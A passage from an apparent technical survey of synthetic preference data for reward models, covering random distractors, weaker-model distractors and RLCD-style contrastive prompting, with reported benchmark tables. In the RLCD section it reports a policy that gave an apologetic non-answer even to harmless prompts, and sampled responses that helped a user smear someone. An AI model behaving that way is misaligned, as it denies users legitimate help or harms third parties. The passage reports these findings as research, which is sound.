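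Rule 4 also uses search. ChatGPT answers a question once from relevant passages and once from irrelevant ones, and the second answer is the distractor.

In a 220-million-parameter model, rule 1 raised the mean reciprocal rank of the top-voted answer on new Stack Exchange questions from 0.312 to 0.643. On a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which was not in the training data, it rose from 0.111 to 0.545. However, both tests mixed the real answers with about 40 answers to similar questions, the same kind of distractor that rule 1 provides. Rule 4 likewise raised the score for ranking search passages by relevance from 0.094 to 0.250.

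The gains were much smaller on tests without off-topic answers. On pairs of answers written by WebGPT, a language model with web search, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 55.7%, still below the 56.7% from always choosing the longer answer. Rosset and colleagues also had people compare language models' answers to 500 difficult research questions. Adding rule 1 to rule 0 lowered agreement with these judgements from 38.3% to 34.2%. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

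Rule 2 ranks ChatGPT's answers with search results above its answers without them. Agreement reached 56.5% with this rule and 66.8% with all six rules, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4 as a judge. Rules 0 and 1 use only answers written by people, so part of the improvement from rule 2 may come simply from including text written by a language model.

### Adding random distractors to ordinary preference pairs

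Both responses in an ordinary preference pair are on topic, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, the model can reach 80% accuracy by comparing lengths. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", adds random distractors to make the reward model use the prompt.

Each prompt keeps its own two responses and borrows the two responses from each of two other pairs, picked at random. Three rules label any two of these six responses:

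- If both belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, it is the chosen response, even if it lost in the original pair.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the label is a tie.

Comparing the prompt's own two responses with the four borrowed ones gives eight new examples, and comparing the borrowed ones with each other gives six more.

These examples weaken shortcuts because the borrowed responses include other prompts' chosen responses, which now lose or tie despite their length and formatting. Suppose that 10% of chosen responses begin with a certain phrase and no rejected response does. In the original data, a response with the phrase always beats one without it. Across the original pair and its 14 additions, an average of 0.48 examples have the phrase only in the winner, 0.38 only in the loser, and 0.58 in just one of two tied responses. If a tie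 counts as half a win, responses with the phrase now have a 53% win rate against those without it.

The remaining 3 points come from the original pairs, which are still in the data. By this count, the augmentation only reduces the influence of such features, although Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that it removes that influence completely.

Most of the new examples are too easy to change the model much, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary model on about 700,000 pairs and ran it on half of the new examples. They kept an example only if the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labeled 0.5. This left 2.4 million examples, including the original pairs. The filter probably also weakens shortcuts, since a model that relies on one will make mistakes when the losing response has the shortcut feature, and the filter tends to keep those examples.

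Their model, based on Gemma-2-9b-it, reads both responses together and returns the probability that the first is better, so it is not a reward model in the sense of one that gives each response a single score. They also used its judgements to train policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for the AlpacaEval judge's preference for longer responses.

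| Measure | Original pairs only | With random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best of 64, length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO, length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO, raw win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |

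Much of the improvement concerns length. The best-of-64 responses shrank from an average of 2,992 characters to 1,770, while the raw win rate of the DPO policy rose by only 2 points. Liu and colleagues also tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality but doesn't address other shortcuts. With DPO, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3%, achieving about three-quarters of the gain. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, so the useful additions are the pairs that compare a relevant response with a borrowed one.

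Reasoning is the exception, with a loss of 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code, but this would explain only a lack of improvement, not a loss. The additions may have diluted the comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions, since a borrowed response provides no information about which of two solutions is right.

To test a shortcut other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and retrained both models. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to the start of 5 to 50% of them at random, and counted how often each model selected a response with the phrase. A model unaffected by the phrase would select these responses as often as they occur. If the phrase is added to 5% of responses, a model that always ranks them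 above the others would select one for 96% of the prompts with 64 candidates, since the remaining prompts have none. The model trained with random distractors selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

This phrase is unrelated to the prompt, which is the easiest case for the method. But random distractors would reinforce a feature that goes with certain prompts, such as numbered steps in answers to how-to questions, because it also helps to identify the prompt.

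### Random and model-written distractors compared

Using 11 million tokens of mathematical web text and no preference labels, Fan and colleagues raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and on its mathematics section by up to 16.1 points. The 7.7-point gain came from batches in which many distractors were from the same document as the true continuation. Two passages from one document share their topic and notation, so the reward model has to follow the argument to tell which comes next. These results don't show that random distractors are enough, because the gain was only 0.8 points when the distractors came from unrelated passages.

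Across five random initialisations, an untrained reward model based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, barely above chance.

Fan and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter version of their reward model. The accuracy of a small Llama policy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with a Skywork reward model trained on curated preferences. But the 7-billion-parameter network with an untrained scoring layer also raised accuracy to 39.9%, so training on web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

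The closest comparison of random and model-written distractors uses image captions instead of chat. Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images and text, and tested them on Multimodal RewardBench, where chance is 50%. They trained the whole network in some runs and only a scoring layer in others, so results are comparable only within each type of training.

| Chosen response | Distractor | Part trained | Accuracy |
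|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption | Human caption of another image | Whole network | 55.9% |
| Human caption | Same caption, mechanically altered | Whole network | 58.2% |
| Human caption | Mostly the same caption, mechanically altered | Scoring layer | 68.2% |
| Human caption | The policy's caption of the same image | Scoring layer | 36.0% |
| The policy's caption | Same caption, mechanically altered | Scoring layer | 68.9% |
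| No training | | | 56.3% |

The model trained on captions of other images ranked 99% of new pairs of that kind correctly but did no better on the benchmark than the untrained model. The formula predicts this lack of improvement for a test in which both responses concern the right image.

Replacing the random captions with the policy's own gave far worse results. That reward model had learned to distinguish human-written text from model-written text, which is harmful on a benchmark where models wrote both responses. The captions it chose also contained more invented objects than captions picked at random. When the policy wrote the chosen caption and the distractor was an altered copy of it, accuracy recovered to 68.9%. The damage therefore came from pairs in which authorship revealed the label, not from model-written text itself.

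Similar problems occur in document retrieval, where a model ranks documents by relevance to a query. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) reports that retrievers trained on distractors written by language models were weaker than those trained on distractors found by search. Many of the model-written distractors were so close to the correct document that they may have been false negatives. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), retrievers trained only on model-written distractors failed almost completely.

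In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), which trained a policy directly by DPO on school mathematics problems with a correct solution as the chosen response, harder distractors did produce better final policies. This fits the formula, since a wrong solution to the same problem forces a comparison of quality, while a response to another problem does not. Random distractors still have one advantage over written ones if they come from the same pool as the chosen responses, as in Liu and colleagues' eight mixed pairs. Both sides then have the same authors and habits of style, so only the match with the prompt separates them.

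## Distractors taken from a weaker or different model

A small language model usually stays on topic but answers worse than a large one. A developer can therefore make preference pairs by sending each prompt to two sources, such as a human expert and a language model, or a large model and a small one. The developer then labels each response by its source, with the better source's response as the chosen one and the weaker source's as the distractor.

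These labels are right only on average, because the weaker source sometimes gives the better answer. They also make the reward model sensitive to every difference between the sources, since the reward that best fits the labels is the log ratio of the probabilities the two sources assign to a response. As the worked example with formatted and plain answers showed, the reward model learns mainly about quality only if no stylistic habit separates the sources more sharply than quality does.

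### Human text ranked above model text

Any good piece of human writing can be paired with a model's text on the same subject, which serves as the distractor. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this while looking for easily obtained data to pre-train a reward model before fine-tuning it on a small set of real preferences. In their standard Reddit data, people had written both comments in each pair. For a variant, they fine-tuned a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better comments, then replaced the worse comment in each pair with the model's text.

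They then fine-tuned the reward models on other tasks. Pre-training on the variant gave clearly better results on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. It gave somewhat better results on pairs of summaries ranked by people, and mixed results on a set of ethics tests.

Askell and colleagues suspected that the gains depended on whether people or language models had written the test items. Language models wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but none of the ethics items. A reward model that has learned to recognise machine-written text has an advantage on HellaSwag, regardless of how well it can predict everyday events. Three kinds of test are too few to confirm this explanation, but the gains were larger on tests with more model-written text.

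In another experiment, the same researchers took care that the labels did not depend on who wrote the response. They collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, threw away the human implementations and had code models write new ones. They then used the tests to sort these into correct and incorrect versions. If they had used the human originals as chosen responses, the reward model could have learned to tell human code from model code instead of correct code from incorrect code. Li and colleagues' reward model for image captions, described above, failed in this way.

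### Accuracy that is too high

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, trained several reward models on a mixture of human-labelled and synthetic pairs. The model card for *Reward model trained from human feedback* gives their accuracy on held-out pairs from three datasets. In the first, WebGPT, people compared answers to questions, and in the second they compared summaries. The third, which the card labels only "SytheticGPT", is probably a public collection of synthetic pairs named after GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters.

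| Text encoder | WebGPT | Summaries | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.07% | 66.84% | 99.85% |
| ELECTRA-large | 59.30% | 68.66% | 99.85% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 61.13% | 72.23% | 99.94% |

The best model made about 6 mistakes per 10,000 synthetic pairs, compared with nearly 3,900 per 10,000 on WebGPT. OpenAssistant says on the model card that the synthetic pairs probably contain a surface pattern that makes the better answer trivial to identify.

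Human annotators disagree, which limits accuracy on the first two sets, while labels based on the source contain no disagreement. This explains part of the difference. The distractors may also have been so much worse that any competent model would reject them, but these reward models were not good at comparing answers. The smallest scored 59.07% on WebGPT, barely above the 56.7% that Rosset and colleagues reported for always choosing the longer answer. A model this weak probably relied on something easier to detect than quality to get 99.85% of the synthetic pairs right.

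When pairs are labelled by which model wrote each response, held-out accuracy measures how easy it is to tell the sources apart. Pairs that are easy to tell apart soon stop contributing to training, but the feature the reward model used to sort them can still affect its scores unless other training data counteract it.

### Ranking whole sets by model size and prompt

Two sources give one pair of responses per prompt, but a developer with several models can rank a larger set. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, using LLaMA, a family of language models without instruction tuning. Their method, ALMoST, assumes that larger models give better responses than smaller ones, and that responses improve when the prompt contains more or better example conversations.

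Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts and had five combinations of model and example set answer each one. They took the standard set of examples from Askell and colleagues and wrote a second set, called "faithful", to elicit longer, more faithful answers with more attention to format.

As a check on the assumed order, GPT-4 compared each combination's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model. It judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, for 160 judgements per combination.

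| Assumed rank | Model | Examples in the prompt | Wins over Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3 faithful | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5 standard | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3 standard | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3 standard | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1 standard | 12 |

The order holds for the first three ranks. The last two are indistinguishable, so a label that puts the fourth response above the fifth is close to random. The quality of the examples mattered more than model size. The 7B model with faithful examples won 52 times, more often than the 30B model with five standard examples.

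Kim and colleagues then filtered the pairs with heuristics and a reward model. The heuristics discard responses that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know". They also drop a pair if the chosen response is no longer than the distractor and is more than half a standard deviation shorter than the average for its set, because very short responses are often failed generations. The reward model was trained on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, and a pair is kept only if this model scores the chosen response above the distractor. Five responses to each of 10,000 prompts give up to 100,000 pairs, of which 13,687 were used for training.

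They tested the resulting reward model on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's human preference data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always choose the longer response | 59.4% |
| Synthetic pairs without the heuristic filter | 55.5% |
| Synthetic pairs without the Stack Exchange filter | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange pairs | 63.7% |
| Synthetic pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| 11,738 human-labelled pairs, single-turn only | 65.2% |
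| 43,835 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |

A reward model trained on the synthetic pairs did as well as one trained on a similar number of human-labelled pairs, without any new annotation. But the Stack Exchange filter uses human judgement from users' votes, and a reward model trained on those votes alone scored only 1.5 points lower. Without the filter, the model trained on synthetic pairs still beat the length rule by 4 points, so the assumed order contains information about quality.

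Length probably accounts for some of the heuristic filter's large effect. Kim and colleagues designed its length rule to avoid a length bias, but the rule removes only pairs whose chosen response is no longer than the distractor, so it strengthens the link between length and the label. The faithful examples, which encourage long and carefully formatted responses, also strengthen this link. The human annotators tended to prefer longer responses too.

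The reward model was still useful for selection. Kim and colleagues had LLaMA-30B write demonstrations for training a 7B policy, using either its first answer or whichever of four answers the reward model scored highest. The policy trained on the selected answers beat Alpaca-7B in 54.3% of GPT-4's judgements, compared with 40.0% without selection. After PPO, human judges preferred the policy to Alpaca in 55.0% of comparisons. It won a quarter of its comparisons with Vicuna, a policy trained on ChatGPT's answers, and tied another quarter.

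### Two weak models improve a stronger one

In ALMoST, the best responses came from a model larger than the policy. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the larger model is unnecessary. They hypothesize that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the "delta"), even if the policy could already write something better than both.

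The experiments use DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with r(x, y) replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the starting policy's probability, so the log-ratio result applies here too. If β is 1, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by p/q and rescales them, just as in reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

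A policy can end up more accurate than the models that supplied its training data because training multiplies the policy's own odds of being correct by the ratio of the two sources' odds. Suppose the sources are correct 60% and 40% of the time, which are odds of 1.5 and 0.67, and the policy starts at 70%, which is odds of 2.33. The ratio of the sources' odds is 2.25, so training raises the policy's odds to 5.25, or 84%.

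Geng and colleagues tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with instruction tuning but no preference tuning. The original Tülu 3 preference data contained responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o ranked at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but always ranked a small model's response above that of an even smaller model from the same family. Jailbreak resistance in the table is the average of three tests of whether the policy withstands prompts designed to get around its safety training.

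| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The best cheap dataset performed as well as the original. In the first row of cheap data, the model that wrote the chosen responses averages only 45.8 on the same benchmarks, more than 11 points below the policy that improved by learning from it. Imitating the chosen responses alone does not produce this improvement. In a pilot experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, imitating weaker models' chosen responses lowered the eight-benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

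The size labels agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of the pairs from the two larger Qwen models. Replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's lowered the average slightly, to 62.9, so the disagreements did little harm.

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap has to be by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses in these pairs were better than the policy's own and that DPO was lowering the probability of both. That problem is specific to training a policy directly, so a separate reward model might still learn something useful from these pairs.

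A third result is less reassuring because the paired responses did not differ in quality. Geng and colleagues gave the chosen response three bold section headings and the distractor two. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per response, but after DPO on these pairs it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, training hardly changed the number. The policy went far beyond the data, as it did with correctness, because DPO amplifies any consistent difference between the chosen response and the distractor.

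The jailbreak results may show what happens when the larger model is worse on a particular quality. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model on most benchmarks but easier to jailbreak, with a resistance of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy learned this difference along with the useful ones. But resistance also fell by 8 points with the Llama pair, where the larger model is more resistant, so this can't be the whole explanation. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it too, which suggests that the shared prompts are partly responsible. Model size indicates only overall ability, so a developer who cares about one particular quality has to check that the larger model is better at it.

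### Why the other differences might cancel

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and an ideal one. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher. On average, training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Their component along the ideal vector is α_c − α_r, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The student improves if

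(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

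One reason to take both teachers from the same model family is that errors they share cancel out in the comparison between their responses. But the remaining differences between real models are systematic. If the larger model writes longer answers on almost every prompt, and the policy already tends to write too much, training on that difference makes the fault worse.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model of that name, applies delta learning to long chains of reasoning. Further imitation of reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but the same texts became useful again as chosen responses when the developers paired them with much poorer ones. They made the distractors as weak as possible to widen the gap in quality.

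These results only partly apply to separate reward models. The two methods share a loss, so the same differences between the sources affect the scores. But the experiments measured policies' benchmark results, not how accurately a reward model ranks responses. During reinforcement learning, a separate reward model also has to score text that neither source would have written, and a preference for headings or length can do more damage there than on a fixed set of responses.

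### What a single pair of models teaches besides quality

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine the systematic differences that the random-teacher argument leaves out. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a bulleted list. If the better source uses it at rate p_c and the weaker one at rate p_r, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

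½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the two rates are 80% and 20%, the accuracy is 80%. More data from the same two models will not reduce this accuracy, because the gap between the rates comes from the models themselves.

Equal rates over the whole dataset don't rule out a stylistic shortcut either. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its recipes, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, lists are equally common in chosen responses and distractors. But a reward model also receives the prompt as input, so it can learn to favour lists in mathematics and penalise them in recipes, which would identify the chosen response 80% of the time for both kinds of prompt.

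To measure such differences, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, including bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer. For one pair of Olmo 2 models, a simple classifier using only these features scored a randomly selected chosen response higher than a randomly selected distractor 83% of the time. For another pair, which they picked as an extreme example, it did so every time.

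They then compared DPO on single-pair data with DPO on the original Olmo 2 data, which used the same prompts but had an AI judge rank responses from many models. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks. The single-pair figures are averages over five pairs of models. The last column is for data from nine models, which Curci and colleagues sorted into three tiers of ability, ranking responses from a higher tier above those from a lower one.

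| Policy | Many models, judged labels | One pair, labels by size | Nine models, labels by tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Data from a single pair of models gave much smaller gains than judged data for every policy. Using nine models helped three of the four policies, which fits the explanation that stylistic habits predict the label less well when many models supply both the chosen and rejected responses. On average, the extra models closed only about 28% of the gap to the judged data.

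The remaining gap could come from the judged dataset's labels, its responses, or how much better its chosen responses are than the rejected ones, since it differs from the other datasets in all three. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic features and retrain, which they considered impractical on such varied data, so the evidence linking those features to the poor results is indirect.

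Curci and colleagues' findings also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data using a single pair of models, for both Tülu 3 and a 7B Olmo 2 model. Curci and colleagues trained a 1B Olmo 2 model, which lost an average of 0.14 points with single pairs and gained 4.80 with judged data. Length may explain part of the conflict. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the larger model's response was longer more than 80% of the time. In Geng and colleagues' best pair, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), apparently because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. But Curci and colleagues' Olmo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and did little better. Their five pairs did not include Geng and colleagues' best one, so nobody has yet shown whether the choice of models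 or the rest of the training setup caused the different results.

Separate reward models are also sensitive to which model wrote a response. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen scored responses from those same families. Each group ranked its own family's responses higher than the other groups did. Reward models trained on Tülu preference data also favoured Tülu responses more than those trained on Skywork's data did. These effects were slight, but the reward models were trained on ordinary preference data. Training on pairs in which one family always wins pushes a reward model much more strongly towards favouring that family.

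### Learning to tell models apart without ranking them

If a reward model is going to learn authorship anyway, a developer can train it explicitly on that task and address quality later. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called policy discriminative learning (POLAR). The reward model takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and scores how well the candidate matches the reference. Because it needs the reference, it is not a reward model in the usual sense.

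For each prompt, Dou and colleagues draw two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first writes two responses, a₁ and a₂, and the second writes one, b. With a₁ as the reference, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

The chosen response comes from the same model that wrote the reference. Because the models are drawn at random, a strong model's response is the distractor as often as it is the chosen one. A score that ignored the reference could do no better than chance, so this stage gives no style a general advantage. When it is clear from the reference which model wrote it, the best score is the log ratio of the candidate's probability under that model to its average probability under the other models in the pool.

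Dou and colleagues pre-trained the reward model on 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text. They then fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The labels reflected response quality only in fine-tuning, where the best response served as the reference, the second as the chosen response and the third as the distractor.

Leaving the ranking until later may help. Askell and colleagues found that pre-training on ranked pairs transferred less well than pre-training on separate judgements of whether each text was good or bad. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the gap was about 5 points. They suspected the reward model first had to unlearn the ranking from pre-training, and POLAR's first stage has no fixed ranking to unlearn.

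Given the best response as a reference, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model ranked the second-best response above the third-best 81.0% of the time on science and mathematics prompts, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. Dou and colleagues also used POLAR as the reward model for PPO training, which raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. A conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters raised it to 49.6.

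These comparisons combine the effects of pre-training, human rankings and reference answers. To separate these effects, Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which scored 56.5 before this training, with versions of the reward model that lacked one or more of the three.

| Reward model | 1.8B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and references | 59.5 | 60.8 |
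| Human rankings, references and pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training reward models to tell models apart added 3.1 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. The versions without pre-training predicted human preferences about as well, so the benefit appeared only when a policy trained against the scores. Pre-training the larger model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, while fine-tuning took 16 GPUs for about half an hour.

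The references also add work, since every training prompt needs a good answer before reinforcement learning can begin. References alone are not enough, because fine-tuning the same policy to imitate them left its average at 56.4. In early experiments, Dou and colleagues found that a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning can sometimes be used instead, and that the reward model still scored correct responses higher.

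## Prompting one model for a better and a worse response

Pairs from two different models reflect every difference between those models. A developer can avoid this by having one model write both responses, instructing it to do well for the chosen response and badly for the distractor. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) calls this reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation.

### How RLCD makes a pair

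Yang and colleagues began with about 40,000 prompts for each of three tasks: replying harmlessly in conversations that are often offensive, replying helpfully to questions, and outlining stories. RLCD then has four steps:

1. Write two versions of the prompt. The positive version has a description such as "(harmless response)" just before the point where the model starts its reply. The negative version has "(harmful response)" in the same place.
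2. Have one language model reply to both versions.
3. Label the reply to the positive version as the chosen response and the other reply as the distractor, without comparing them.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs, then use its scores to train a policy by PPO.

The generator was LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B, neither of which had instruction tuning. The policy was always LLaMA-7B.

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the wording of the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. The log ratio explains both rules. Write π for the generator's probabilities. The best reward for response y to prompt x is then

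r(x, y) = log[π(y | x, positive) / π(y | x, negative)] + c(x)

Both probabilities come from the same model, so any tendency that doesn't depend on the description cancels out. The reward measures whatever the description changes, whether or not the developer intended the change. In early trials, for example, the descriptions mentioned politeness, and the policy soon learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of these mentions. When the descriptions specified harmlessness but not helpfulness, the policy often gave harmless replies that had nothing to do with the conversation.

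Because the method picks up such small hints, the paper suggests that matching the wording of the two prompts often matters more than making the contrast strong. Its own prompts don't always match closely. One pair contrasts "ethical response" with "toxic response", and in another, one prompt asks for an outline with interesting twists and the other for a very generic outline.

### The reputation example

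The usual alternative was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a judge, here the same model, picks the better one. Yang and colleagues compare the two methods using a conversation in which a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation. The assistant has already suggested forging a document, and the user now wants to make an insulting claim about the person.

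Both RLAIF responses help the user. One suggests posting the claim on Twitter, and the other advises making it more general. Neither is clearly better, but the judge gave them 42% and 58% chances of being the better response, a wider gap than in about 60% of the pairs it judged. A reward model trained on this label learns mostly noise.

RLCD's positive prompt produced a reply warning that the claim is probably false and could have serious consequences for the person's life. The negative prompt produced a reply encouraging the user to go ahead, even though the claim has no justification. A reader comparing the two would prefer the first reply, which is also the one RLCD labels as preferred.

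### Agreement with human preferences

Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data.

| Task | Generator | Judged pairs from one prompt (RLAIF) | Contrasting prompts (RLCD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 7B | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 30B | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness | 7B | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness | 30B | 66.2% | 66.7% |

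An accuracy of 52.4% is close to chance, since sampling error on 2,000 pairs is about plus or minus 2 points. RLCD leads by 17 points on harmlessness at 7B mainly because the RLAIF reward model did far worse than chance. Reversing all its choices would have given 64.4%, so its errors were systematic. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the worse one just because the word "harmful" appears in the prompt. Their scoring instructions also included helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

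Showing the judge a few worked examples raised RLAIF's accuracy on harmlessness to 40.6% at 7B and 57.0% at 30B, the latter slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. But the policy trained with this 30B judge gave the same apologetic non-answer to many prompts, including one in which the user only mentioned taking a flight to Atlanta.

The labels contained many errors. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, agreed with 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels at 7B and 60% at 30B, and with 68% and 74% of RLCD's helpfulness labels. This reward model also makes mistakes, so the true share of false negatives is uncertain, but asking LLaMA for a bad response clearly often failed to produce a worse one. The reward model agreed with RLAIF's labels less often on every measure, between 44% and 66% of the time.

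Even so, the policies differed clearly with the 7B generator. People compared 200 pairs of replies per task on an eight-point scale, and Yang and colleagues converted the ratings into a score for each policy. The two scores sum to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. RLCD's policy scored between 5.6 and 6.0 against RLAIF's on the three tasks, but only between 4.5 and 4.8 with the 30B generator. Length may explain part of the 7B result, because RLCD's replies to the helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens and RLAIF's about 35.

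### Relabelling the same pairs with a judge

RLCD differs from RLAIF in both its responses and its labels. To test the effect of the labels alone, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's responses, had the generator relabel them with RLAIF's scoring prompts, and trained a second policy on the result. GPT-4 compared the two policies' replies to 1,000 prompts per task. The table shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on RLCD's original labels.

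| Task | 7B generator and judge | 30B generator and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

LLaMA-7B was much better at writing a worse response on request than at recognising one afterwards. On helpfulness, the 30B model did about equally well at both tasks. For outlines, GPT-4 preferred the relabelled version by 63.6% to 36.4%.

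The outline result depends on GPT-4's evaluations, which can differ from people's. When GPT-4 compared RLCD with ordinary RLAIF on outlines at 30B, it preferred RLAIF by 64% to 36%, but people slightly preferred RLCD. Yang and colleagues did not have people evaluate the policies trained on relabelled pairs, so it is safer to conclude that the judge's labels had become as good as those from the prompts than that they had become better.

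The RLCD paper also tested whether the method won only because its positive prompt produced better chosen responses. In a 7B variant, both responses came from the positive prompt and the judge labeled them. RLCD beat this variant in 81% of comparisons on harmlessness and 90% on helpfulness, so the negative prompt also contributed to RLCD's advantage. The choice of method mattered less when human preferences replaced some of the synthetic data. With 20% human data in both training sets, RLCD's win rate over RLAIF on helpfulness fell from 85% to 56%.

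### When the prompt is more reliable than the judge

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to make the trade-off precise. Suppose the quality of a response varies around an average set by the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. Let d be the gap between the averages for the positive and negative prompts. The label by construction is correct when the positive response is better, which has probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The judge scores each response as its quality plus a random error and picks the one with the higher score.

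The table gives the accuracy of each kind of label on the same pairs for two judges, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5.

| Gap d | Label by construction | Judge, error 1 | Judge, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 76% | 79% | 88% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 98% |

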